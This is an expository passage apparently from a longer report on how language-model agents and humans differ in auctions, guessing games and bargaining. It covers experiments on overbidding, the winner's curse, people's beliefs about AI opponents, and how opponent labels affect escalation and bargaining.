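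In first-price auctions, both people and the three models that don't reason at length mostly bid above the equilibrium, but this agreement may be a coincidence. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found that GPT-4o bid on average 0.82 of its value when the winner paid the highest bid, and 0.88 when the winner paid the second- or third-highest. With three bidders, the first-price equilibrium is to bid two-thirds of one's value, so bidding a similar fraction of value can be overbidding under one rule and underbidding under another. GPT-4o also wrote short plans before bidding, and in 60% to 68% of them it said it would bid below its value, whichever payment rule applied, which is consistent with this explanation.

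People respond to the payment rule more sensibly than GPT-4o does. Kagel and Levin found that human bidders did not bid exactly as theory predicts, but changed their bids in the predicted direction when the payment rule changed. A designer who uses human data to forecast how bids will change under a new payment rule should not expect GPT-4o's bids to change in the same way.

Newer models mostly bid their value. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of second-price auctions with values up to $49, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed it by an average of three cents, although Claude Sonnet 5 missed by $8.70 under one rewording of the rules. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two open models under one strategy-proof mechanism. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equaled its value in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B's did so only once. The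 human estimate of overbidding is therefore too high for newer models too, but by less than for older ones.

### The ranking of formats

Sometimes a designer only needs to know which of two auction formats bidders will play worse. Estimates of this from human-only experiments also held for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Like people, all three models deviated more from theory in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. They also bid more accurately in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions, as people do, wherever there were enough bids to compare the two.

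Shah and colleagues measure the agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. The five private-value settings form ten pairs. The human and GPT-4o results agree on which setting has the larger error in eight pairs and disagree in two, so tau is (8 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.60. Identical rankings would give 1 and reversed rankings −1. Both disagreements involve the clock with hidden exits, and in one of them the human figures differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each had enough bids in four settings, and tau was 0.67 for both.

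A simplified eBay auction among copies of GPT-4o gave a comparable result. The winner made their decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed closing time, but in 2 of 30 where a late bid extended the auction. Roth and Ockenfels had found the same contrast among people, who bid at the last minute far more on eBay, where closing times were fixed, than on early Amazon auctions, where late bids extended the auction.

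The results for GPT-5-mini and Llama-3-8B limit how far the finding generalizes. GPT-5-mini's tau was −0.33, but its errors were 0.1%, 0.2% and 1.4%, which are too small for their order to matter. For a bidder like this, theory gives a better forecast than the human ranking. Llama-3-8B made errors above 38% in every private-value setting, and its tau over the three of these with sealed bids was −1.00. A designer who chose a second-price auction because people find it easier would have picked the format that this model played worse.

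So the human ranking holds for models that can follow the rules but can't solve the auction. All three models in that group are now well over a year old. Shah and colleagues propose using panels of such models to screen designs meant for people, which is different from forecasting how current models will bid.

Part of the agreement between models and people may also come from the number of bidders. Suppose a bidder always bids 85% of value. With three bidders, this is 27.5% above the first-price equilibrium and 15% below the second-price equilibrium, which is to bid one's value, so the first-price auction looks harder. With five bidders, the first-price equilibrium rises to 80% of value, so the same bid is only about 6% above it and the second-price auction looks harder. The models bid in groups of three, while Kagel and Levin's people bid in groups of five and ten. Repeating the model auctions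 with five bidders would be a cheap way to test how much of the ranking holds. The number of bidders doesn't explain the clock and eBay results, so the models' agreement with people is probably not all a coincidence.

Newer models that all do well in textbook auctions can still perform differently from one another in other auctions. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tested several in a changing market where bids include more than a price. In one version of the market, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each won about 86% of auctions and made over $6 per win, while GPT-5.4 won 71% and made $2.50 per win.

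### How alike the errors are

Estimates of how much errors vary between bidders are also unreliable. About 40% of the plans that the older models in Zhu and colleagues' study wrote for sealed-bid auctions were word-for-word duplicates of another plan by the same model for the same value, and duplicate plans always came with the same bid. Errors shared in this way don't average out in a large auction.

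Models also vary less than people when they act as sellers. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had models set reserve prices between 0 and 100 in 60 second-price auctions, and compared these with the reserves people set in the same task. They ran 40 copies of each model and gave each copy the age, gender and field of study of a real participant. People's reserves averaged 27.3 (standard deviation 23.3), compared with 16.1 (11.7) for GPT-4o and 18.2 (7.6) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Repeating the experiment produced almost the same sequences of reserves, with correlations above 0.99.

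For the two distributions of bidders' values in that experiment, the most profitable reserves are about 42 and 63, whatever the number of bidders. People and models both set reserves too low on average, and the models' were lower. The models still earned slightly more per auction than people (33.0 to 34.5, against 32.8), probably because they rarely set a reserve so high that the object went unsold. In this experiment, an estimate based on human sellers would have been about right for the models' profits but too high for their reserves.

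### Common values and the winner's curse

Oil companies that bid for the same field risk the winner's curse, because the oil is worth roughly the same to all of them but each has only its own survey to go on. To avoid overpaying, a company has to work out what the field is likely to be worth if its own estimate is the highest.

A small example in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) shows what goes wrong when bidders skip this step. Two bidders in a second-price auction each see a private number between 1 and 4, with all values equally likely. The object is worth the sum of the two numbers to either bidder. Someone who sees x might reason that the other number is 2.5 on average and bid x + 2.5. If both bidders do this, the one with the higher number wins and pays the other's number plus 2.5. A winner who saw x therefore makes a profit of x − 2.5, whatever the other number is, and loses money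 if x is below 2.5. In equilibrium, each bids 2x, as if the other number equaled their own. The winner then pays twice the lower number and always makes a profit.

More bidders make the problem worse because the highest estimate then overshoots the true value by more on average. In Shah and colleagues' common-value auctions, each bidder saw the true value plus an error of up to $20 in either direction. If errors are uniform between −e and +e, the highest of n estimates overshoots by an average of e(n − 1)/(n + 1). With e = $20, that is $10 for three bidders and $15 for seven.

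GPT-4o did not correct enough for this. In first-price auctions, its winners lost $2.54 on average with four bidders and $5.55 with seven, and no winner made a profit with seven. Under the second-price rule, winners gained $1.30 with four bidders and lost $2.83 with seven. The rules stated the range of possible true values, so a bid at the bottom of the range could not have lost money. People show the same pattern. In Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment, winners lost about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven.

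All five models, like people, did worse in first-price than in second-price common-value auctions. This was the only ranking from human experiments that also held for GPT-5-mini, which bid almost perfectly when it knew its own value but had errors of 30.2% in first-price and 14.8% in second-price common-value auctions. It could not rely on a dominant strategy or a familiar formula in these auctions, because it had to infer what winning implied about the item's value. Designers of common-value auctions therefore have more reason than designers of private-value auctions to keep the warning about overpayment from human experiments, although the size of the loss needs to be measured again.

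The size of the winner's curse varies for people too. In *The impact of language on decision-making*, Fu, Grant and colleagues ran common-value auctions in Beijing with 357 native Mandarin speakers and found a smaller winner's curse when participants used English.

### When equilibrium bidding is poor advice

If models depart from equilibrium, people who bid against them may do better by departing from it too. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (ICLR 2026) examined this in common-value auctions with ChatGPT and DeepSeek as bidders. When their estimates of the object's value were high, both models lowered their bids somewhat, but not enough to avoid the winner's curse. Feedback from earlier auctions reduced their losses. The equilibrium bid was not always the best response to these models, and its advantage shrank further as auctions grew larger and the object's value became more uncertain.

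The study used simulated bidders in place of people, some of them programmed to play the equilibrium. It therefore shows that people could have a reason to bid differently against models, but it does not estimate the response effect, which depends on whether real people notice that reason and act on it.

In the two-number auction, the equilibrium bid can be a mistake against an opponent who naively bids their own number plus 2.5. A person who sees 2 loses 0.5 whenever they win, so they should bid low enough never to win. The equilibrium bid of 4 wins, and loses money, whenever the opponent's number is below 1.5. A person who sees 3 gains 0.5 whenever they win, so they should bid above 6.5 to be sure of winning. The equilibrium bid of 6 misses some of those gains.

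But models that bid out of equilibrium don't always change a person's best bid. Consider a first-price auction with private values spread evenly between zero and M. A person with value v faces two models that each bid a fixed fraction c of their value, where c is at least two-thirds. A bid of b beats both with probability (b/cM)², so the expected gain is (v − b)(b/cM)². The best bid is 2v/3, which is the equilibrium bid, because c affects how often the person wins but not which bid is best. GPT-4o bid 0.82 of its value on average, so its human rivals would win less often than in equilibrium but would have no reason to change their bids.

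### Prices and winners in a mixed auction

A hypothetical example shows how these differences can affect a second-price auction with both people and models. Three bidders value an object at 60, 50 and 40. Assume that every human bidder bids 1.08 times their value, the average in Li's experiment, regardless of who else is bidding.

If all three are people, they bid 64.8, 54 and 43.2. The bidder with value 60 wins and pays 54. A seller who assumed truthful bidding would have forecast a price of 50, so the human-only estimate of overbidding improves the forecast.

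Now suppose the bidder with value 50 is a model that bids 0.9 times its value. The bids are 64.8, 45 and 43.2, so the price is 45. The object still goes to the bidder who values it most, but the estimate of the average overbid fails. The seller would have predicted the price more accurately by ignoring that estimate and forecasting 50.

Suppose instead that the bidder with value 60 is a model that bids 0.8 times its value, while the other two are people. The model bids 48, and the person with value 50 wins with a bid of 54 and pays 48. The winner's value is 10 below the highest value, so 10 of surplus is lost. The human-only estimate of efficiency failed here because it relied on bidders' errors being similar enough to keep their bids in the same order as their values. The price forecast of 54 was also wrong, but correcting it would not recover the lost surplus.

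This loss would not have appeared if the model had been tested only against copies of itself. Three copies bidding 0.8 times their values would bid 48, 40 and 32, and the bidder with the highest value would win at a price of 40.

A model that bids exactly its value reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a person with a slightly lower value can still overbid and win.

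## Measuring what people believe about language-model opponents

A designer who knows how models play can work out the composition effect. The response effect, the change in people's own play, depends on people's expectations of what models will do, which may be wrong. Barak and Costa-Gomes tested this by having the same people play the guessing game for money, first against other people and then against two chatbots.

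### The same students against two kinds of opponent

The 72 participants were students, mainly from quantitative subjects other than economics, who came to a laboratory in April 2024 in four sessions of 18. The main game was the two-thirds version with three players and a £3 prize, shared equally in a tie. The students first played this game and several variants against others in their session, and later played the main game against ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody saw any results until the end, so the only information the students received about their opponents was the description.

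The researchers had collected the chatbots' numbers two months earlier by giving the same rules to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Both chose 50, which is what a level-0 player picks on average. Claude 2 wrote that 50 balanced the risks of guessing too high and too low. ChatGPT 3.5 justified its choice by citing the "centipede game", which is a different game.

The students expected the chatbots to play better than this. Their average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the chatbots. The share who chose zero, the equilibrium, rose from 4.2% (3 students) to 15.3% (11 students). Half the students guessed lower against the chatbots, by 18.2 on average. More than a third guessed higher, by 7.3 on average, and the rest didn't change their guess. Subtracting 6 from each student's guess against people would therefore give the correct average against the chatbots but mispredict most individual guesses.

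Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute most of the fall to the extra zeros. Without the zeros, the averages were 30.5 against people and 27.2 against the chatbots. If only the share of zeros had changed, the overall average would have dropped to about 25.8, so the extra zeros account for a little over half of the fall.

### What the mistaken belief cost

A group of two models guessing 50 and one student making the average guess of 23 averaged (50 + 50 + 23)/3 = 41, compared with 29 for groups of students. Students guessed lower when they played with models, but the group average rose because models made up two-thirds of the group and guessed much higher. The composition effect was 2/3 × (50 − 29) = +14 and the response effect was 1/3 × (23 − 29) = −2. A designer who knew only that people expect clever play from chatbots would have wrongly forecast a lower average.

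The students lost no money by this mistake, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. If the student guesses x, the average is (100 + x)/3 and the target is two-thirds of that, or 2(100 + x)/9. The student wins if the target is below the midpoint between x and 50, which is (x + 50)/2. Multiplying both by 18 gives 4(100 + x) < 9(x + 50), which simplifies to x > −10 and is true of every allowed guess. The target was 27.3 for a student who guessed 23 and 22.2 for a student who guessed zero, so both won. A student who chose zero expecting a three-way tie would have anticipated £1 and received £3.

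At the end, the students could look up what the chatbots had chosen. In many real mechanisms, participants learn only whether they won, so a mistake like this could go uncorrected for a long time.

A guess of zero can also lose. If the other two players guess 20 and 30, the average is 16.7 and the target is 11.1, so the player who guessed 20 wins. In general, zero beats two positive guesses only if the higher is less than 1.25 times the lower. The students' zeros won because the two chatbots made similar guesses, as copies of a single model often would.

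Larger and more recent models usually guess well below 50. Suppose both chatbots had guessed 18 and the student still guessed 23. The group average would be (18 + 18 + 23)/3 = 19.7 and the target 13.1, so the chatbots would split the prize. The human-only estimate of 29 was 12 too low in the real experiment, but it would be 9.3 too high in this example. The error changes sign with the model, even though the students' beliefs and guesses are the same.

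### Two beliefs behind the same number

After the chatbot game, the researchers asked the students to explain their choices in their own words. Of the 11 who chose zero, six wrote that the models could reason their way to zero, for example because the models knew similar tasks. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero, so that everyone would share the prize. One expected the models to cooperate at least with each other.

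The expectation of cooperation is odd because cooperating in this game, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, doesn't increase the players' total winnings. The prize is £3 however many people share it. Three players who tie get £1 each, and three equally skilled players who compete also get £1 each on average, though sharing removes the risk of getting nothing.

Barak and Costa-Gomes point out that any common number produces a tie, so players don't have to choose zero to share the prize. But if two players chose 25, the third could guess 24 and take the whole prize, since the target would be 16.4. Zero is the only common number from which no player gains by switching. The students who expected cooperation at zero had therefore probably worked out the equilibrium and also attributed goodwill to the models.

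Designers need to know which belief people hold, because the two can lead to different behaviour in other mechanisms. In a first-price auction, someone who expects capable rivals will expect bids near the equilibrium, while someone who expects cooperative rivals may bid less, thinking they will hold back. In an ultimatum game, a purely calculating model should accept a tiny offer, so a person who expects to face such a model may offer very little. A person who expects the model to care about fairness has more reason to offer an equal split.

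Even people who are sure that a model will cooperate may either cooperate in return or exploit it, so their belief alone doesn't predict how they will treat it. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite an experiment by Karpus and colleagues (2021) in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

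Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. People cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds when they couldn't communicate with it, and in 84% when they could chat with it once before each game. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than other participants did with a person, although this gap had faded by the last few games.

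People also seemed to use different strategies against GPT-5.2 than against a person. Against a person, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Against GPT-5.2, it was to cooperate regardless of what the other player did. The researchers estimate that 40% of people did this against GPT-5.2, compared with 15% against a person. These shares are uncertain because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so people had few occasions to retaliate. Still, the experiment suggests that researchers should not infer people's beliefs directly from how often they cooperate.

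### Did the strongest reasoners react most?

Barak and Costa-Gomes wanted to know whether the shift came from students who understood the game. They looked first at the two-player version, in which zero is a dominant strategy. Each student had played it twice, once with a target of two-thirds of the average and once with a target of half the average. Six students chose zero both times and ten chose it once.

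A student could choose zero by luck, so the researchers added two checks. In a control task, each student saw eight randomly drawn numbers and had to enter a guess that would win against them. Of the 72 students, 59 gave the best answer, including all 16 who had chosen zero in a two-player game.

The other check compared the students' choices with their beliefs about one another. Each student received 17 tokens, one for every other person in the session, and spread them across 20 ranges of numbers to show what they thought the others had chosen. The lower number always wins a two-player game, so a choice fits these predictions only if it is no higher than the lowest number the student predicted for anyone. Only 17 students passed this check, and 12 of the 72 met all the conditions.

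These strong reasoners apparently chose zero against the chatbots more often than the rest did (35.7% versus 10%). The difference is suggestive at best (p = 0.066, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 15). The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Barak and Costa-Gomes count 12 strong reasoners, but their test compares a group of 17 with a group of 55. The 17 may be everyone who passed the prediction check, since that group is the same size. Barak and Costa-Gomes also attribute four of the 11 zeros (36.4%) to strong reasoners in one passage, but six in their breakdown of the written reasons. The idea that skilled players react most to models is plausible and worth testing again, but these percentages are too unreliable for a designer to base a forecast on.

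### How far to trust the shift

Every student played against people before playing against the chatbots. Guesses in this game tend to fall with practice even when players get no feedback, so practice could explain part of the drop. The problem is worst in one session, where the three-player game against people was the students' first game. In the other three sessions it came fourth or fifth. When the session where it came first is excluded, the difference in means shrinks from 6 to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.153, with 54 students). The share of students guessing zero still rises from 5.6% to 16.7%, but that is an increase from three students to nine (p = 0.066). Having half the participants play the chatbots first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the opponent.

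The description of the opponents may also have influenced the students. The instructions called the chatbots "advanced" twice but described the human opponents only as "anonymous participants". They also named ChatGPT and Claude without version numbers. By April 2024, GPT-4 had been out for a year and Claude 3 for a month, so some students may have had a fairly accurate idea of a stronger model than the ones they faced.

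Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. In March 2026, Barak's web page still listed the paper as a draft from May 2025. A companion draft on the same page, *Betting on zero*, describes the same shift but appears to use the same participants, so it adds no independent support.

Earlier work with human opponents makes the result more believable. Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, had undergraduates play the two-thirds game in groups of eight. The 91 students who played one another guessed 35.1 on average, and none chose a number below 1. Another 99 students played against economics graduate students whom the instructions described as trained in such games. These 99 guessed 28.6 on average, and 10% chose a number below 1. Both differences are close to those that Barak and Costa-Gomes found with chatbots. Practice can't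 explain the differences between the two groups of undergraduates, because each student played only once.

Agranov and colleagues also found large differences between individuals that the average does not show. They asked 54 students for eight guesses on one sheet, each for a different group of opponents, ranging from seven computers that chose at random to seven graduate students. The average guess fell from 38.6 to 30.8 as graduate students replaced computers. But only 42.6% of the 54 students lowered their guesses steadily, from 34.3 to 16.2 on average. Another 44.4% raised and lowered their guesses without a clear pattern, and most of the rest never changed their guess. If people respond to models in the same way, the response effect comes from fewer than half of them, and its size will depend on who uses the mechanism.

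People also describe AI as rational when researchers ask them directly. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 people rated how either a typical AI or a typical person makes decisions, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average rating was 8.35 for the AI and 4.33 for the person. A second study, with 101 people and separate scales for reason and feeling, had similar results. In an ultimatum game, people who thought they faced an AI played closer to the theoretical optimum, and the analysis linked this to their belief that AI is rational.

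However, the questions were about AI in general, so respondents may have been thinking of film robots as well as chatbots. The ultimatum result also conflicts with other evidence. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites two experiments from 2025 in which people were more likely to refuse poor offers from an AI than from a person, moving them further from the theoretical optimum. So a widespread belief that AI is rational doesn't reliably make people play more rationally against it.

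### Asking about ability and intentions separately

Barak and Costa-Gomes paid students for accurate predictions about other people but didn't ask them for predictions about the language models. Their evidence on what students believed about the models' ability and cooperativeness comes from unpaid explanations by 11 students. A designer can measure such beliefs better, at little cost, by adapting their token task: the designer runs the model 17 times before the session, and people then place 17 tokens on the ranges where they think its guesses fell.

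In the original task, a student scored one point for every token that matched somebody's actual choice. The computer then drew a number from 1 to 17, and the student won £3 if their score was at least that number. Eight correct tokens gave an 8 in 17 chance of the prize. Because the prize is fixed and only the chance of winning varies, cautious and adventurous people have the same reason to aim for a high score. The researchers never paid anyone for both a choice and a prediction in the same game. Otherwise, a student could guess zero, predict that everyone else would guess high, and hope to be paid for one or the other.

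Predicted guesses can't separate beliefs about a model's ability from beliefs about its intentions, since both lead to a prediction of zero. To separate them, the designer needs tasks in which only ability or only intentions could matter.

In the control task, people see eight random numbers, learn that a model had to find a winning guess, and predict in how many of 20 attempts it succeeded. The model has nobody to cooperate with, so the prediction reflects only how capable people think it is. However, the task tests arithmetic more than strategic thinking. The two-player guessing game would be a harder test, but some people might again predict zero because they expect the model to aim for a tie.

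The dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say, is a good way to measure what people believe about a model's intentions. The divider has no strategy to work out, so a person who predicts a generous split is expressing a belief about the model's goodwill. A prisoner's dilemma is harder to interpret, because people might predict cooperation from a model that they think is too naive to notice the gain from defecting. Researchers could also ask people separately how they expect a model to divide money with a person and with another model, since one student expected the chatbots to cooperate with each other.

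| What people predict | If they think models are capable | If they think models are cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Models' guesses in the three-player game | Near zero | The same number for all, probably zero |
| Models' success against eight known numbers | High | Could be anything |
| Models' split in the dictator game | Could be anything | Close to equal |

People's predictions about what a model will do can also differ from their views on what it should do. Niszczota and Antoniou measured the latter with a method by Krupka and Weber, in which people rate how socially appropriate an action is and earn a bonus if they pick the most common rating. The bonus gives them a reason to report the shared norm instead of a private opinion. The two experiments had 2,658 participants in total. In one, people in the UK rated 11 ways of dividing £10. Some learned that a person had made the division,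 and others that a language model had made it on a person's behalf.

People judged a language model's offers somewhat less appropriate than the same offers from a person, although the most common ratings didn't change. In the ultimatum game, they also judged it more appropriate to refuse an offer from a model than one from a person. They didn't judge a model's own refusals less appropriate than a person's. A designer of negotiation rules needs to measure both what people expect a model to do and what they consider appropriate, because someone can correctly predict a low offer from a model and still refuse it on principle.

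A designer can also infer beliefs from choices, without asking about them. The designer could reuse the sheet from Agranov and colleagues with language models in place of the graduate students. In a group of eight, a player's best guess is 7/11 of the average they expect from the other seven. Replacing one random computer, which averages 50, with a model that the player expects to guess g should therefore lower the player's guess by (50 − g)/11. A player whose guess falls by 1 for each added model expects the model to guess 39, and a player whose guess falls by 4 expects it to guess 6.

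The students who steadily lowered their guesses did so by about 2.6 for each additional graduate student among their opponents, which implies that they expected graduate students to guess about 21. Agranov and colleagues give 14.8 for the same belief, and 24.3 in one place, so anyone who borrows the method should redo the calculation. The method also works only for people who respond sensibly to the mix of opponents.

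By the same reasoning, the students' average guesses in the three-player game, 29 against people and 23 against chatbots, imply that they expected average guesses of about 51 from people and 40 from chatbots. Hardly any students may have held exactly those beliefs, because the figure of 40 combines students who expected chatbots to guess zero with students who expected much higher guesses.

A designer can learn why people hold a belief by putting them in teams. Each person sends a teammate a suggested number and an argument for it before the teammate makes a final choice, which gives the sender a reason to explain the suggestion well. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) used this approach in the two-thirds game with 72 people. From the messages, the researchers could tell what 35 of them thought non-strategic players would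 choose on average, and 13 of the 35 gave exactly 50. With chatbots as the opponents, the same messages would show whether people argue from the models' ability or from their goodwill. About half the participants may not mention the belief the designer is looking for, so this method works better alongside paid predictions than instead of them.

People don't always act on the beliefs they state, whichever method a designer uses to measure those beliefs. In another study that Barak lists, written with Costa-Gomes, about 40% of decisions in one-shot games were not the best ones given the player's stated beliefs. In the guessing experiment, 55 of the 72 students failed the check that compared their choice in the two-player game with their predictions. A designer should therefore estimate the response effect from people's choices, and use their stated beliefs to judge whether that estimate is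 likely to hold for a different model or mechanism.

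## Separating what people are told from whom they face

People who play differently against a language model may be reacting to what the model does or to what they have been told about it. To separate these causes, Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, define an *opponent effect* as the change in an outcome when the opponent changes but its description stays the same. An *information effect* is the change when the description changes but the opponent stays the same.

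A designer needs to estimate the effect of the opponent separately from the effect of what people are told. The opponent effect depends on the particular model and may vanish when the supplier updates it. The information effect comes from the wording of a notice, which the designer can often choose. Suppose bids fall by a tenth when a platform adds model bidders and announces them. New wording may reverse the fall if the announcement caused it, but will have no effect if the models' bidding did. An experiment can't separate these causes if it only compares people who know they face other people with people who know they face a model, because the opponent and the description change together.

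An opponent effect is also different from a response effect. It can include the model's own bids as well as people's reactions to them.

### The escalation trap

Ferraz and Houf used an all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay what they bid but only the higher bidder wins. Two players competed for a prize of 100 points, worth 20 pence. Each click raised a player's bid to 5 points above the highest bid so far, and players could raise again even while ahead. Only the player who was behind could end the round, by conceding or by doing nothing for ten seconds.

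Suppose a player has bid 95 and the rival leads with 100. Conceding loses 95 points, while bidding 105 and winning the 100-point prize loses only 5. The player pays the 95 either way, so the decision is whether to risk another 10 points for a chance at 100. That makes sense if the rival is more than 10% likely to give up next. But after the raise, the rival is behind and has the same decision to make. Each raise can look sensible while the bidding climbs to a level where even the winner loses points.

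The best choice depends on whether the player expects the rival to quit, so a description that changes this expectation could change the price. The payment rules may also have encouraged escalation in every condition. Participants kept a fixed fee and lost nothing if they finished with a negative balance, so someone far below zero had little reason to save points.

### Crossing descriptions with opponents

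Ferraz and Houf recruited 1,395 people in the UK through Prolific, an online panel, in February and March 2026. Each person played 30 rounds against a single opponent, either another participant or one of two neural networks. Ferraz and Houf trained both networks, neither of which was a language model, on about 104,000 decisions from 206 pairs of people. One network learned to imitate typical human play. The other gave more weight to decisions that had turned out well, and Ferraz and Houf described it in the instructions as "an AI trained to play optimally".

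Ferraz and Houf varied how they described opponents without telling participants anything false. They told some participants that their opponent was one of two types with equal probability, then drew the type at random. The table shows how many pairs received each combination of description and opponent type, with a dash where the combination would have required deception.

| What participants read | Faced a person | Faced the imitator | Faced the optimiser |
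|---|---|---|---|
| "an opponent" | 49 | 56 | 55 |
| a human | 206 | – | – |
| an AI trained to imitate humans | – | 52 | – |
| an AI trained to play optimally | – | – | 55 |
| a human or the imitator | 28 | 59 | – |
| a human or the optimiser | 27 | – | 59 |
| the imitator or the optimiser | – | 54 | 55 |
| a human or an AI | 52 | 60 | 58 |
| an AI | – | 55 | 53 |

Comparisons along a row hold the description fixed and show opponent effects. Comparisons down a column hold the opponent fixed and show information effects. Ferraz and Houf combined them all in one regression:

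**Price = α + β₁(faced imitator) + β₂(faced optimiser) + γ₁(human named) + γ₂(imitator named) + γ₃(optimiser named) + γ₄("AI" named, no details) + error**

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true of the pair and 0 if it isn't. A type counts as named whether the description gave it as certain or only as possible. The price is the pair's average closing price over the 30 rounds. Ferraz and Houf estimated the median because a few pairs with very high prices would have dominated a mean. In 14.2% of pairs, the average price was higher than the prize.

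When two people faced each other and had read only "an opponent", the estimated median price was 56.2 points (α). Naming a human as a certain or possible opponent raised the median by 6.7 points, or 6.7% of the prize (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 12.3). Naming the optimiser lowered it by 8.8 points (1.8 to 15.8), and facing either network lowered it by 9.3 points. The predicted median for someone who read "a human or the optimiser" and faced the optimiser is therefore 56.2 + 6.7 − 8.8 − 9.3 = 44.8 points, compared with 46.9 if the same person had read only "an opponent".

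### How far to trust the labels

Neither the plain label "an AI" (−3.2 points) nor the mention of an imitator (+0.3) had a detectable effect. Ferraz and Houf conclude that people respond to the content of a description rather than to the bare distinction between human and machine. The evidence for this is limited, because chance could easily produce the 5.6-point gap between the plain label and the optimiser label, given the uncertainty they report. The 15.5-point gap between the human and optimiser labels is much less likely to be due to chance.

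Each pairing of a description with the opponents it allowed had its own session. The session in which everyone was told they faced a human came first, because the networks were trained on its data. Differences between sessions could therefore explain part of the effect attributed to what people were told. The regression also assumes that a label has the same effect whoever the opponent is, and that "might be a human" has the same effect as "is a human".

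Many participants apparently didn't believe what they read about their opponent. When asked at the end, for a small reward, whether they had faced a person or an AI, 78% said an AI, as did 61.4% of those who had read that they certainly faced a human. Their beliefs while bidding are unknown, but if they already had doubts then, a label they trusted might have had a larger effect.

Exploratory analysis suggests that the labels mainly affected people who were already winning. Participants raised their own leading bid more often when the label named a human and less often when it named the optimiser. Neither label detectably changed how often they answered a rival's bid. Perhaps a possible human rival makes people competitive, while an optimising machine makes pressing an advantage look futile, but the experiment didn't test this.

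### What the opponent effect contains

The price fell by 9.3 points against the networks, but it includes the networks' own bids. People's contribution to the price rose by about 4 points, which is not distinguishable from no change, so the fall seems to come from the networks' bids. Most of the opponent effect in this auction therefore looks like a composition effect.

People bid differently against the networks, partly because one feature of the software forced them to. The networks never conceded when they were only one step behind, so a person could win a round only by raising again while ahead. People made roughly ten more such raises per round than they did against another person. That increase reflects a programming choice, so a designer can't treat it as a general human reaction to AI.

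The opponent effect also changed sign during play. In the first round, the median price was about 75 against a network and 47 between two people. By the third or fourth round, prices against networks had fallen below those between people. The 30-round figure would therefore have the wrong sign for a mechanism that people use only once.

### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4. In March 2026, 78 participants in Osaka each played ten rounds of a bargaining game over 100 points. Player 1 proposes a split, which player 2 can accept or refuse with a counteroffer. If player 1 refuses the counteroffer, player 1 makes a final offer. If player 2 refuses that, both get nothing.

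Delay is costly. With each new stage, player 1's points keep only 0.6 of their value and player 2's only 0.4. If both care only about their own points, the equilibrium follows from working backwards:

- In stage 3, player 2 would get nothing by refusing, so player 1 can keep all 100 points. After two delays these are worth 100 × 0.6² = 36.
- In stage 2, player 2 must offer player 1 something worth at least 36. An offer of 60 does it, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. Player 2 keeps 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
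- In stage 1, player 2 will therefore accept 16, so player 1 offers 16 and keeps 84.

Only two of the 390 opening offers that people made were 16 or less. The 26 participants in each condition in the table made 130 opening offers between them.

| | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, whose earnings may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
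| Opening offers of exactly 50 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds that ended without agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points less than they offered one another. The experiment changed both how the partner was described and how it behaved, so it can't show which caused the gap. Opening offers in the first round can reflect only the description, but later ones can also reflect what participants had learned about the model. In Fu and colleagues' regression, the gap grows from about 2 points in round 1 to about 5.5 in round 10. Learning would produce such a pattern, but the growth is small enough to be due to chance.

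### When the agent's earnings go to a person

The condition in the last column is closer to practice, because most commercial agents bargain on someone's behalf. In it, each participant had a 50% chance of receiving what a copy of the agent had earned against someone else. Whatever a participant conceded to the agent might therefore go to another participant. Participants had to infer this from the payment rule, and most understood it.

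People became more willing to accept the agent's low offers, but their own opening offers to it didn't rise on average. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 rounds, so people in the two conditions were answering nearly identical offers from the same model, and a difference in opponent doesn't explain the change in acceptance. Refusing an offer of 40 still denied the agent 60 points, but now those points might have gone to a fellow participant.

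The payment rule also makes this explanation more convincing. Participants received their own earnings only half the time, so refusing an offer out of spite cost them half as much as before. That alone should have led to more refusals, but there were fewer. Generosity also cost less, so it is more surprising that offers didn't change. Fu and colleagues suggest that player 1's strong position outweighed concern for the beneficiary.

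The change in acceptance reflects only 18 refusals in one condition and 3 in the other. A few people who refused repeatedly could account for much of the difference, although it remains statistically significant when the analysis allows for repeated decisions by the same person.

### Trust and cooperation when ChatGPT decides

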